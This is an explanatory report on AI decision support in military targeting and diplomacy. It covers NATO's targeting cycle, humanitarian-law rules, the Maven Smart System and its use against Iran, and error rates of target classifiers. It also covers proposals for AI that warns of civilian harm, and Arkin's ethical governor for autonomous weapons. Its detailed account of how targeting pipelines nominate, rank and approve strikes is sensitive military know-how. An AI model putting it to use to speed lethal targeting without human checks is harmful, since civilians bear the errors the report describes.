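# Using AI in Military and Diplomatic Decisions to Reduce Suffering, and Who Answers for the Results

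## Decisions about war and peace, the law that governs them, and where AI comes in

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence, suggest targets and plan attacks. Diplomats and mediators use it, or propose to use it, to forecast violence and prepare agreements. In most of these uses, the software is an AI decision support system, which analyses data and suggests assessments, targets or options to a person who decides. Supporters expect such systems to spare civilians and shorten wars. Critics expect more strikes and weaker human judgement, with nobody clearly answerable for mistakes. Judging either claim requires knowing how armed forces decide to attack, what the law requires of them, and what people mean by reducing suffering.

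### The targeting cycle

A planned air strike comes late in a long staff process called the targeting cycle, in which armed forces find, check, approve, attack and assess a target. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting manual, divides the cycle into six phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Political leaders set limits, and the commander states what attacks should achieve | The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad categories of target; the joint force commander chooses among them |
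| 2. Target development | Staff study the opponent's forces and build a file on each possible target | A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, normally under the commander, accepts or rejects each target |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets to weapons or non-lethal means and estimate the damage to civilians | Staff recommend a draft list to the commander |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander ranks the targets and considers any civilian harm that staff could not plan away | The joint force commander gives final approval; the resulting list is a formal order |
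| 5. Planning and execution | Air, land, maritime and other component commands plan the missions and carry them out | Component commanders, within the authority the joint force commander has delegated |
| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the effects, track civilian casualties and advise on whether to strike again | The joint force commander |

A commander may delegate the authority to approve an attack down this chain, depending on the type of target and the expected civilian harm. Decisions on politically sensitive targets go up to the alliance's strategic headquarters or to national capitals. Legal advisers take part throughout, but commanders remain responsible for targeting. The joint force commander is normally responsible for the no-strike list, a register of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, that planners must not target.

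The table describes deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to complete the checks. NATO also provides for dynamic targeting, against targets that appear or move during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff must then finish the same checks in whatever time remains. The procedure does not cover close combat or self-defence.

Other armed forces count the phases differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that in practice phases overlap, run in both directions and sometimes happen at once. Force is used during execution, but the decision to use it may have begun much earlier. A name that software adds to a list in phase 2 can therefore influence a commander's approval in phase 4, when the reasons for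 the suggestion may no longer be visible.

### Three rules and one substation

International humanitarian law, which many armed forces call the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war fight, regardless of who started it. A separate body of law, chiefly the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may resort to force. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, the rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I to those conventions, a 1977 treaty, with parallel rules in customary law. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice, applies even to states that have not joined the Protocol, such as Turkey, and also covers civil wars.

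Three of the rules come up in almost every argument about military AI, and one example can illustrate all three. An electricity substation stands at the edge of a town. One of its lines feeds a barracks that houses a brigade headquarters, and another feeds a hospital. The opposing commander wants to destroy the substation.

*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The substation probably passes this test if the headquarters depends on it and a blackout would hamper the brigade, but probably fails if the headquarters runs on its own generators. The law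 has no intermediate "dual-use" category with its own rules, and every object is either military or civilian, according to an analysis at Just Security, a law and policy forum. The attacker also has to judge this substation on its own facts, and cannot declare the enemy's whole energy sector a military objective. The hospital remains protected whether or not the substation is a lawful target.

Attacking a military object may still be unlawful under the rule of *proportionality*, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. There is no formula for weighing days of disruption at a headquarters against patients at risk, so attackers must make a judgement in good faith on the information available at the time. That judgement depends heavily on what counts as expected harm. The blast might injure nobody, while the blackout stops ventilators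 and water pumps. ICRC (2024), in its recommendations on explosive weapons, uses a damaged substation or transformer to illustrate such indirect effects, which spread from one service to another and tend to build up over time. Lawyers increasingly agree that attackers must count the indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, but have not settled how far along the chain of effects that duty extends.

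*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Queguiner's study of these duties sets out Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians and requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. NATO takes "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in all the circumstances. For the substation, precautions could include confirming which line serves the barracks and cutting only that line, choosing a weapon that disables a switch but leaves the transformer intact, or waiting until the hospital has backup power.

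The attacks on Ukraine are on a much larger scale than this example. *Health Care in the Dark* (2024), by Physicians for Human Rights and Truth Hounds, reports that by June 2024 Russian attacks on energy infrastructure had cut the country's available generating capacity by 85 percent. After such damage, losing one more substation does far more harm than losing the first, because the grid has less left to replace it.

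The legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), uses a substation of the same kind to show what AI can change. A planner working without a model can foresee a blackout but has little idea how long it will last or how far it will spread, which leaves the commander wide discretion. A system that models the grid's load and the services that depend on it can estimate how long the power will be off, which districts will lose it, and how water supplies and hospitals will be affected. The rule stays the same, but the commander now has more foreseeable harm to weigh. The model can also mislead, because wartime data often miss improvised repairs and informal supply routes, and the commander may overlook harm that the model leaves out. Geairon reasons largely from civilian uses, such as managing power grids, because armed forces disclose little about how their own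 tools work.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate often confuses decision support with "killer robots", or autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. They need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that not every drone is autonomous, since the operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force.

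A decision support system does not carry out the attack itself. Blanchard and Bruun describe three things it may do, singly or together: describe a situation, such as by flagging vehicles in drone footage; predict events, such as where enemy troops will move; and recommend a target or a course of action. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something intervenes, whereas the same error in a decision support system harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers can limit an autonomous weapon in advance by type of target, area and duration, but the safety of decision support depends on whether the user is able to doubt the output and has time to check it.

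No public count of military AI systems exists, and outsiders often cannot tell how much a human contributed to a given attack, but specialists agree that most of the activity is in decision support. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call it a central military use of AI, and Geairon finds deployment concentrated in the stages before force is used. One reason is that satellites, drones and intercepted communications yield far more data than analysts can read, and software such as the US military's Maven Smart System is meant to sort it. Decision support can also help develop targets, carry out missions and assess the results, whereas autonomous weapons are used only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is probably still more aspiration than fact. A third reason is that a commander can adopt a tool that sorts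 images without changing who approves a strike. Autonomous weapons have been used more narrowly, and ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes their existing use as mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present, though the organisation sees those limits loosening.

A single machine can be of either kind, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said in September 2026 that the group's working description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Blanchard and Bruun put more weight on how armed forces configure and command a system.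 They warn that an operator who approves suggestions quickly, without real checking, effectively turns decision support into an autonomous weapon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

The classification matters for regulation because the main treaty talks cover only autonomous weapons. Even on these weapons, states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 only to work on an instrument for two more years, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

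### Diplomatic uses

Blanchard and Bruun mention conflict forecasting and wargaming among the uses of decision support, and both also have uses outside the military. Forecasting systems estimate where violence is likely, so that governments and aid agencies can prepare or intervene. Consultation software gathers and groups the views of more people than negotiators could meet in person. Simulation lets officials rehearse a crisis or a negotiation, sometimes with language models playing the governments. Language models are AI systems that developers train on text to answer questions and draft documents, and they can also draft or compare the clauses of an agreement. The most ambitious proposals are for mediation, in which a third party helps people or states negotiate an agreement. The software would look for terms that both sides might accept.

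A person still decides in each case, but diplomacy has no six-phase cycle with a validation board, as targeting does. It does have a check that targeting lacks, because a proposed clause takes effect only if the other side agrees to it, while people near a substation have no say in whether it is struck. Errors also take longer to show. If a poor forecast sends monitors to the wrong province, months may pass before anyone can say what difference that made.

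### What "reducing suffering" can mean

Civilian harm covers death, injury and the loss of homes or essential services, whether or not the attack was lawful. A strike can satisfy all three rules and still leave a ward without power. People who say AI will reduce suffering may mean fewer civilian deaths per strike, fewer civilian deaths in total, a shorter war, no war at all, or less harm to the soldiers on either side. Progress toward one of these goals can set back another.

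The clearest conflict is between reducing civilian deaths per strike and reducing total civilian deaths. Speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want decision support, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, or to attacks launched before anyone has noticed that civilians are there. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a month, each killing two civilians on average. If a new system halves the deaths per strike but lets staff process enough targets for 300 strikes a month, the monthly toll rises from 200 to 300.

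A defender of the system could reply that the faster campaign ends the war sooner. If the war would otherwise have lasted twelve months, the old method would have killed 2,400 civilians. The new one kills that many in eight months, so it saves lives only if it shortens the war by more than a third. That depends on the enemy's willingness to go on fighting, which a count of deaths per strike doesn't measure. Such counts also tend to miss the people who die later because they lack clean water or a working hospital. Giorgou and Zeith (2023), legal advisers at the ICRC, stress that war does great harm to civilians in this indirect way.

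The other aims can also conflict. Destroying a power grid might hasten a surrender but harm the patients who depend on it. A government that expects a quick war with few civilian deaths may be more willing to start one, although a visible ability to strike accurately might also deter an opponent. The proportionality rule does not count enemy combatants as civilian harm, so a system that spares civilians but kills many more combatants looks humane when only civilian deaths are counted, but not when combatants' deaths are included. Attacking from a distance protects the attacker's own troops, but it can make it harder for them to see who is near the target.

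### Three senses of accountability

Legal accountability means that a state or a person answers to a court, tribunal or disciplinary body for breaking a rule. Political accountability means that leaders must explain their decisions to legislatures and voters, who can remove them from office. Moral accountability means that a person deserves blame or owes amends for a harm, whether or not a court or voters act on it.

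Suppose the commander approves the attack on the substation after software wrongly shows the hospital on a different power line, and patients die. If the staff did everything feasible to verify the map, a court may find no violation. A parliament could still demand to know why the armed forces bought the software. An analyst who noticed something odd and let it pass may also deserve blame that no statute covers. The ICRC and Blanchard and Bruun agree that legal responsibility stays with humans and cannot pass to a machine. Even so, there may be no single person who meets the usual conditions for blame, a problem that philosophers and lawyers call the responsibility gap.

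All three kinds of accountability depend on whether someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards. NATO requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases 2 and 4, when the board validates targets and the commander approves them. Geairon argues that when AI has shaped a decision, the record must also show how people interpreted and weighed its output. If the file holds only the AI's suggestion and a signature, an investigator could not tell whether the commander had considered the hospital.

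## How AI turns intelligence into suggested targets

The Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir, is the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, and the best-documented AI decision support system in use. It handles much of phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle, from finding possible targets to matching them with weapons. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The account draws on unpublished Palantir documents and on *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of the public information about Maven comes from Palantir or from officials who champion the system, and other information is often classified.

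### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, follows Manson in dating the software's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner.

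The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, and the test went badly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 the corps could do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure compares peacetime exercises with a real war, so it probably overstates how much the software helped.

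In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the long-term defence budget, by the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

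### The data

In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since grown. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* cites a Pentagon figure of about 6 million pages a day for text alone. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

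The main problem at this step is outdated data. A database entry that lists a building as a barracks stays that way until someone changes it, even if the building has become a school. The US seems not to have updated its records after a change like this before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran (discussed in a later section).

Copies of a target list can also end up with different entries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from an older copy, the second may attack a protected site. A shared platform largely solves this problem because everyone sees the same list, but it does not correct an entry that was wrong in the original database, and may spread that error to every user.

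### Detecting objects

Computer-vision models search the images and video for objects of military interest. Developers train the models on millions of labelled pictures, and the models then label new ones, usually with a confidence score for each label. On Maven's screen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts are supposed to check the labels.

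Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The models have very likely improved since, but no newer figure for Maven appears to be public. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that a different system, Avengers, detects 70 percent of enemy equipment in live video. That figure doesn't measure how often the software flags something harmless. Such errors matter more for civilians than missed equipment does, because passengers may be killed if the software labels their bus as a military truck.

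Accuracy also drops when conditions change. A model trained on pictures of Europe in winter may fail to recognise tanks in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. In 2021 a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting system had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 percent. He blamed the training data. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence labels would have missed most of those errors.

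An attack can be unlawful even when the software labels its target correctly. Shabibi, again relying on Manson, reports that during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it, so the software's detection was correct even if the survivor's account is true.

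### Combining the sources

Maven then places the detections on a single map with the other intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. An analyst who sees a vehicle in a drone image can now quickly check whether radar or intercepted radio traffic also points to a military unit there.

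Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose an old database lists a building as a headquarters, and an image analyst labels it a headquarters because of that entry. The map now shows two sources that agree, but there is only one piece of evidence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns that armed forces chain several flawed algorithms together, so each passes its errors to the next. If three steps are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73 percent of the time.

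### Nominating and ranking targets

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use the combined data to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven said in March 2026 that the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Public accounts do not explain how it calculates importance. People make the final choice, but the ranking still matters because staff who are short of time will look first at the targets at the top.

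People are harder to identify as targets than radar stations, because membership of an armed group often can't be seen from the air. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, explain that some systems use a person's contacts with others in a network to predict whether they belong to such a group and how senior they are. Israel's Lavender system reportedly also uses communication patterns and movements. These are all proxies, which tend to accompany membership but don't prove it, since a fighter's brother, doctor or landlord may call the same numbers and visit the same houses.

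Using proxies to identify fighters does the most damage when fighters are a small part of the population. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 1 percent are fighters. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag 9,000 fighters and 19,800 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
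| Other people | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 98 percent of the population, but only 31 percent of the people it flags are fighters. The other 19,800 are flagged because even a small error rate produces many errors among 990,000 non-fighters. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population, here 1 percent, the base rate. If it were 30 percent, 95 percent of the people flagged by the same classifier would be fighters. An accuracy figure from a test is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know how common fighters are where the software is searching.

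A second check can greatly improve the list if it uses unrelated evidence. With the same error rates, it would keep 8,100 of the fighters and only 396 of the others, so the list would again be about 95 percent fighters. If the reviewer instead looks at the same phone records that produced the flag, most of the 19,800 non-fighters are likely to stay on the list. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and there is doubt about nearly everyone on the first list.

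### Weapons, legal drafts and approval

Once staff select a target, Maven suggests how to attack it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS notes that the same interface holds information about civilian populations, but public sources do not show whether expected civilian harm affects how the options are ranked. Including it could change the ranking, because the fastest way to strike the substation in the previous section might be the one that cuts off the hospital's power. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan the details of a mission, and would leave both to experienced people.

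It is unclear whether Maven also drafts legal justifications. Military Times reports that Claude wrote them automatically for each strike, and a Guardian report from March 2026, which Madan reproduces, describes "automated reasoning" that evaluates the legal grounds. Neither report explains how this works. CSIS, which had Palantir's own documents, lists no such function. The closest thing it found is a library of policies that can be searched with a language model to decide what intelligence the US may share with its allies.

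If software does write such drafts, they can only be as sound as the facts it receives. If an outdated record lists a building as a barracks, a model can produce a fluent argument that the building is a military objective. Readers could easily mistake that argument for an independent legal check, even though it repeats the error in the record.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. After a person approves an attack on a ground target, Maven can send the target data and firing orders directly to an artillery unit. Staff don't have to retype coordinates, which removes one source of mistakes. After the strike, Klare writes, the system can review damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes. A wrong damage report could lead to a second attack on a site that no longer has any military use.

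### What the language model does

Reports also differ on Claude's part in choosing targets. According to Hvylya's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Maven and Claude together suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and makes them easier to use, but does not directly recommend targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also calls it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of US targeting.

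Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as recommending. Maven's detection and fusion tools are older than Claude, which supports the sceptics. But TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, says that data from satellite images and drone video went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. A model used this way influences which sites a commander hears about, even if it detects nothing in the images itself.

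Language models can also invent information. A one-page summary might state that a building has been empty since January when no source mentions it, and a commander who reads only the summary has no easy way to notice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that armed forces generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically. They favor limiting language models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents that partner countries are allowed to see.

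The model inside Maven has since changed. In October 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements and said the switch had not affected operations. Different models make different mistakes, so experience with Claude's errors may be a poor guide to the new models' errors.

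### The scale of use in Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days, and by 6 April CENTCOM was reporting more than 13,000. The average was about 460 targets a day for the first 13 days and about 280 a day after that, well below the first day's pace. These totals exclude the US strikes of July 2026.

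*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary at Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a slightly higher figure, saying that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The news story it links to dates from 20 March, more than two weeks before the official count passed 13,000, so that story cannot be the source of the 13,500 figure. Counts of strikes and targets also aren't directly comparable, because one target may take several strikes.

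Stanley credits Maven with helping to hit all 13,000 targets, but "helping" could mean anything from first suggesting a site to displaying it on a map. The public counts do not distinguish between these uses or show how many suggestions staff rejected. The number of attacks also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and on target files that staff had prepared before the war.

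Sankar has made the strongest claim about speed. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. He has a product to sell, and his figures cover only planning, not the time that lawyers and commanders spend on each target. The Pentagon has not published a figure for that time.

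## Proposals for using AI to spare civilians, and the objections

The software described so far mainly helps staff find targets and attack them faster. Some researchers want armed forces to use the same techniques to spot civilians staff have missed. The most detailed plan comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US defence research organisation that studied civilian harm during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

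### How attacks go wrong

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents, including cases from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It identifies two main causes of civilian harm, which are misidentification, in which the attacker mistakes civilians for a military target, and collateral damage, in which a strike on a real military target harms civilians nearby. US commanders in Afghanistan assumed that the harm was collateral, and incidents kept rising from 2006 to 2008 despite their efforts. In about half the cases, the attackers had targeted civilians by mistake, an error that more accurate weapons don't prevent.

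In most of the collateral harm cases that CNA reviewed, the people who decided to attack also had not expected to harm civilians. The proportionality rule gives little protection in such cases, because it weighs only the harm that an attacker expects or should expect. The best argument for protective AI is that many of these civilians died because staff lacked a fact they could have found, and software is good at searching large amounts of data for overlooked facts. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later sorted such incidents into 12 pathways to harm, and a warning might help at each one. The argument applies only to accidental harm, because a warning would not stop a force that attacks civilians on purpose.

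### Warnings just before an attack

Lewis and Ilachinski propose starting with four functions. The last column of the table gives the likeliest failures.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting newcomers | Live video of the area around the target | An alert that people or vehicles are entering | Smoke, roofs or poor video hide people; a busy street sets off constant alerts |
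| Spotting changes | The images behind the damage estimate, and newer ones | Differences, such as extra cars beside a building | People who stay indoors leave no visible change |
| Catching a swapped target | The track of a vehicle or group over time | An alert that the vehicle is no longer the original one | Similar vehicles cross paths, or the video breaks off |
| Recognising protected symbols | Images of the site | An alert that a red cross or red crescent is present | The symbol is worn, or fighters are misusing it |

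The arrival of civilians in the target area was among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in on the target before they fire, so they may not see someone approaching until it is too late to steer the weapon away. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding whether to fire. Software could monitor the wider view throughout while the operator concentrates on the target.

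Such an alert can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose civilians enter the area in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. A detector that catches 90 percent of these cases, and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others, gives 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. A false alarm here pauses a strike, whereas a false positive from software that nominates targets can kill someone. The five missed cases are more dangerous, especially if operators start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the area is clear. Operators who see about two false alarms for every real one may also stop paying attention.

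Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when US forces attacked a car, believing its driver was a suicide bomber. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. An alert about people in the courtyard might have allowed time for a second look. US analysts also track a suspect's visits to places linked to the enemy but have no similar process for civilian places, so the car's reported stop at an aid organisation did not count in the driver's favour. However, Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. Detection software would have had to work from the same video.

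RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) proposes a broader search, using foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks) to look for signs of danger to civilians. It cites a US Army training exercise in which a team used social media to discover a planned ambush. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the team's sources were Facebook, Snapchat and Tinder. This method would probably find soldiers who post carelessly much more easily than a family hiding in a cellar without power.

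The evidence for all these functions is still thin. Australia's armed forces have tested symbol recognition in the field and found it useful, but the rest of the CNA proposal depends mostly on judgements about which AI techniques suit which problems. Simpler measures have a better record. After analysts studied the incidents in Afghanistan, new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints helped to cut civilian harm by 20 percent within a year, without AI. Measures meant to protect civilians can also increase harm. Forces there stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, and total harm then rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people. An alert system could have similar side effects, which people would notice only if they measured the results.

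### No-strike lists that keep up with events

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that Palantir has built to catch civilian sites that staff might overlook. The operator enters a proposed target, and the software searches the surrounding area for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings. The search always includes the global no-strike list. That list can be out of date and may omit a school, so Palantir wants to add phone locations, recent photos and videos, and reports from journalists and aid workers. Its AI tools can scan this material for signs of civilians, and a person confirms or rejects each finding before the search uses it.

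The commander's staff choose the search radius, the additional data and how often to run the check. A 100-metre search will miss a school 150 metres away that an explosion of stored ammunition might reach. Phone data disappear when the network fails, and small children do not carry phones. An armed group could post false evidence of civilians to protect a weapons store. If developers automate updates, it would be sensible to let software add sites provisionally but require a person to remove them, because a wrong removal can kill everyone in the building, whereas a wrong addition delays an attack.

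Old target files need the same check as new ones. Business Standard's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a former senior US defence official as saying that the school in Minab may have been on target lists for years, and that someone should have flagged it before the strike.

Data about civilians can also help people who want to harm them. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that a system able to tell friend from foe could also be used to target and kill particular people or groups. Someone who obtained a live map of where families are sheltering could use it in the same way.

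### Modelling the loss of power and water

Geairon extends the idea of modelling the power grid, as in the substation example, to telephone networks, which may carry both military traffic and calls for ambulances. Simulations can show that cutting a network does much more harm at some times than at others, so a commander might choose a less harmful time. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could also model how a particular weapon would damage infrastructure, given the local terrain and building materials.

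A more basic problem, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, is that armed forces often fail to flag attacks near critical infrastructure. An accurate map of pumping stations and power lines would help even without prediction. Predictions also give more weight to harm that is easy to measure. A model can estimate the hours without electricity but, as Geairon points out, is likely to underestimate what a neighbourhood loses when a strike closes a school that also served as a shelter and meeting place.

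A better model makes more harm foreseeable, so a cautious force might prefer not to run one. But Marguiles cites an argument that the legal duty of constant care includes efforts to use new technology, such as AI, to inform the people who plan attacks. On that view, a force with a reliable grid model would need a good reason not to use it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the more ambitious proposal of building the law into an autonomous weapon. Communications of the ACM traces the work to a project he proposed to the US Army Research Office in 2006. The project's best-known product is the ethical governor, a program that sits between the weapon's control system and its trigger. It is named after the governor that kept steam engines within safe limits. The program works in four steps.

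1. The control system proposes an attack. The governor converts sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these statements with coded prohibitions from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when to shoot. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an instruction that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the weapon holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
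4. It tries different weapons and release points, and picks the combination that should destroy the target with the least other damage. If that damage is still too high for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

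The design depends on its first step, in which sensors distinguish soldiers from civilians. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually be able to do this with a known degree of certainty, but it is the hardest part of the problem. If the sensors label mourners as soldiers with high certainty, the remaining steps will apply the rules for soldiers to civilians. The funeral scenario also shows how coding can change a rule. The law protects cultural property, but it does not generally protect soldiers standing near it. The coded version was stricter than the law, but another programmer's shortcut could be more permissive.

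Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects autonomous military robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to fire first to save itself, and it feels no anger or desire for revenge. It could combine information faster than a person and might report crimes it observed. It could also avoid the human habit of distorting new information to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

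CNA's account of checkpoints in Iraq supports part of this argument. US troops there caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on people and vehicles that seemed threatening. Some soldiers shone green lasers to warn drivers, who took them as a signal to go. An expendable machine could wait longer before firing because no soldier's life would depend on it. But the military sharply reduced these casualties later that year by changing its procedures.

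Removing emotion does not remove every motive for killing civilians. Arkin's own list of motives includes ethnic cleansing, profit and military advantage, and a machine without anger could serve any of them if its owners wrote the rules. People under pressure also sometimes show more restraint than the rules require. Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan one night in 2010 when he saw a US convoy under attack from a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they judged that the enemy fire was doing little damage and that bombs might kill civilians. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. A governor with orders to defend the convoy might have released the bombs.

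Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls his prototype "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. But he argues that armed forces may have a moral duty to use them if they ever outperform soldiers.

### Putting numbers on proportionality

The governor's last step needs a limit on acceptable damage. The prototype ranks targets from 1 to 5 by importance and allows no collateral damage for rank 1, low for rank 2, medium for ranks 3 and 4, and high for rank 5. Arkin's team chose these limits only as examples, but any such program needs limits, and the law does not supply them.

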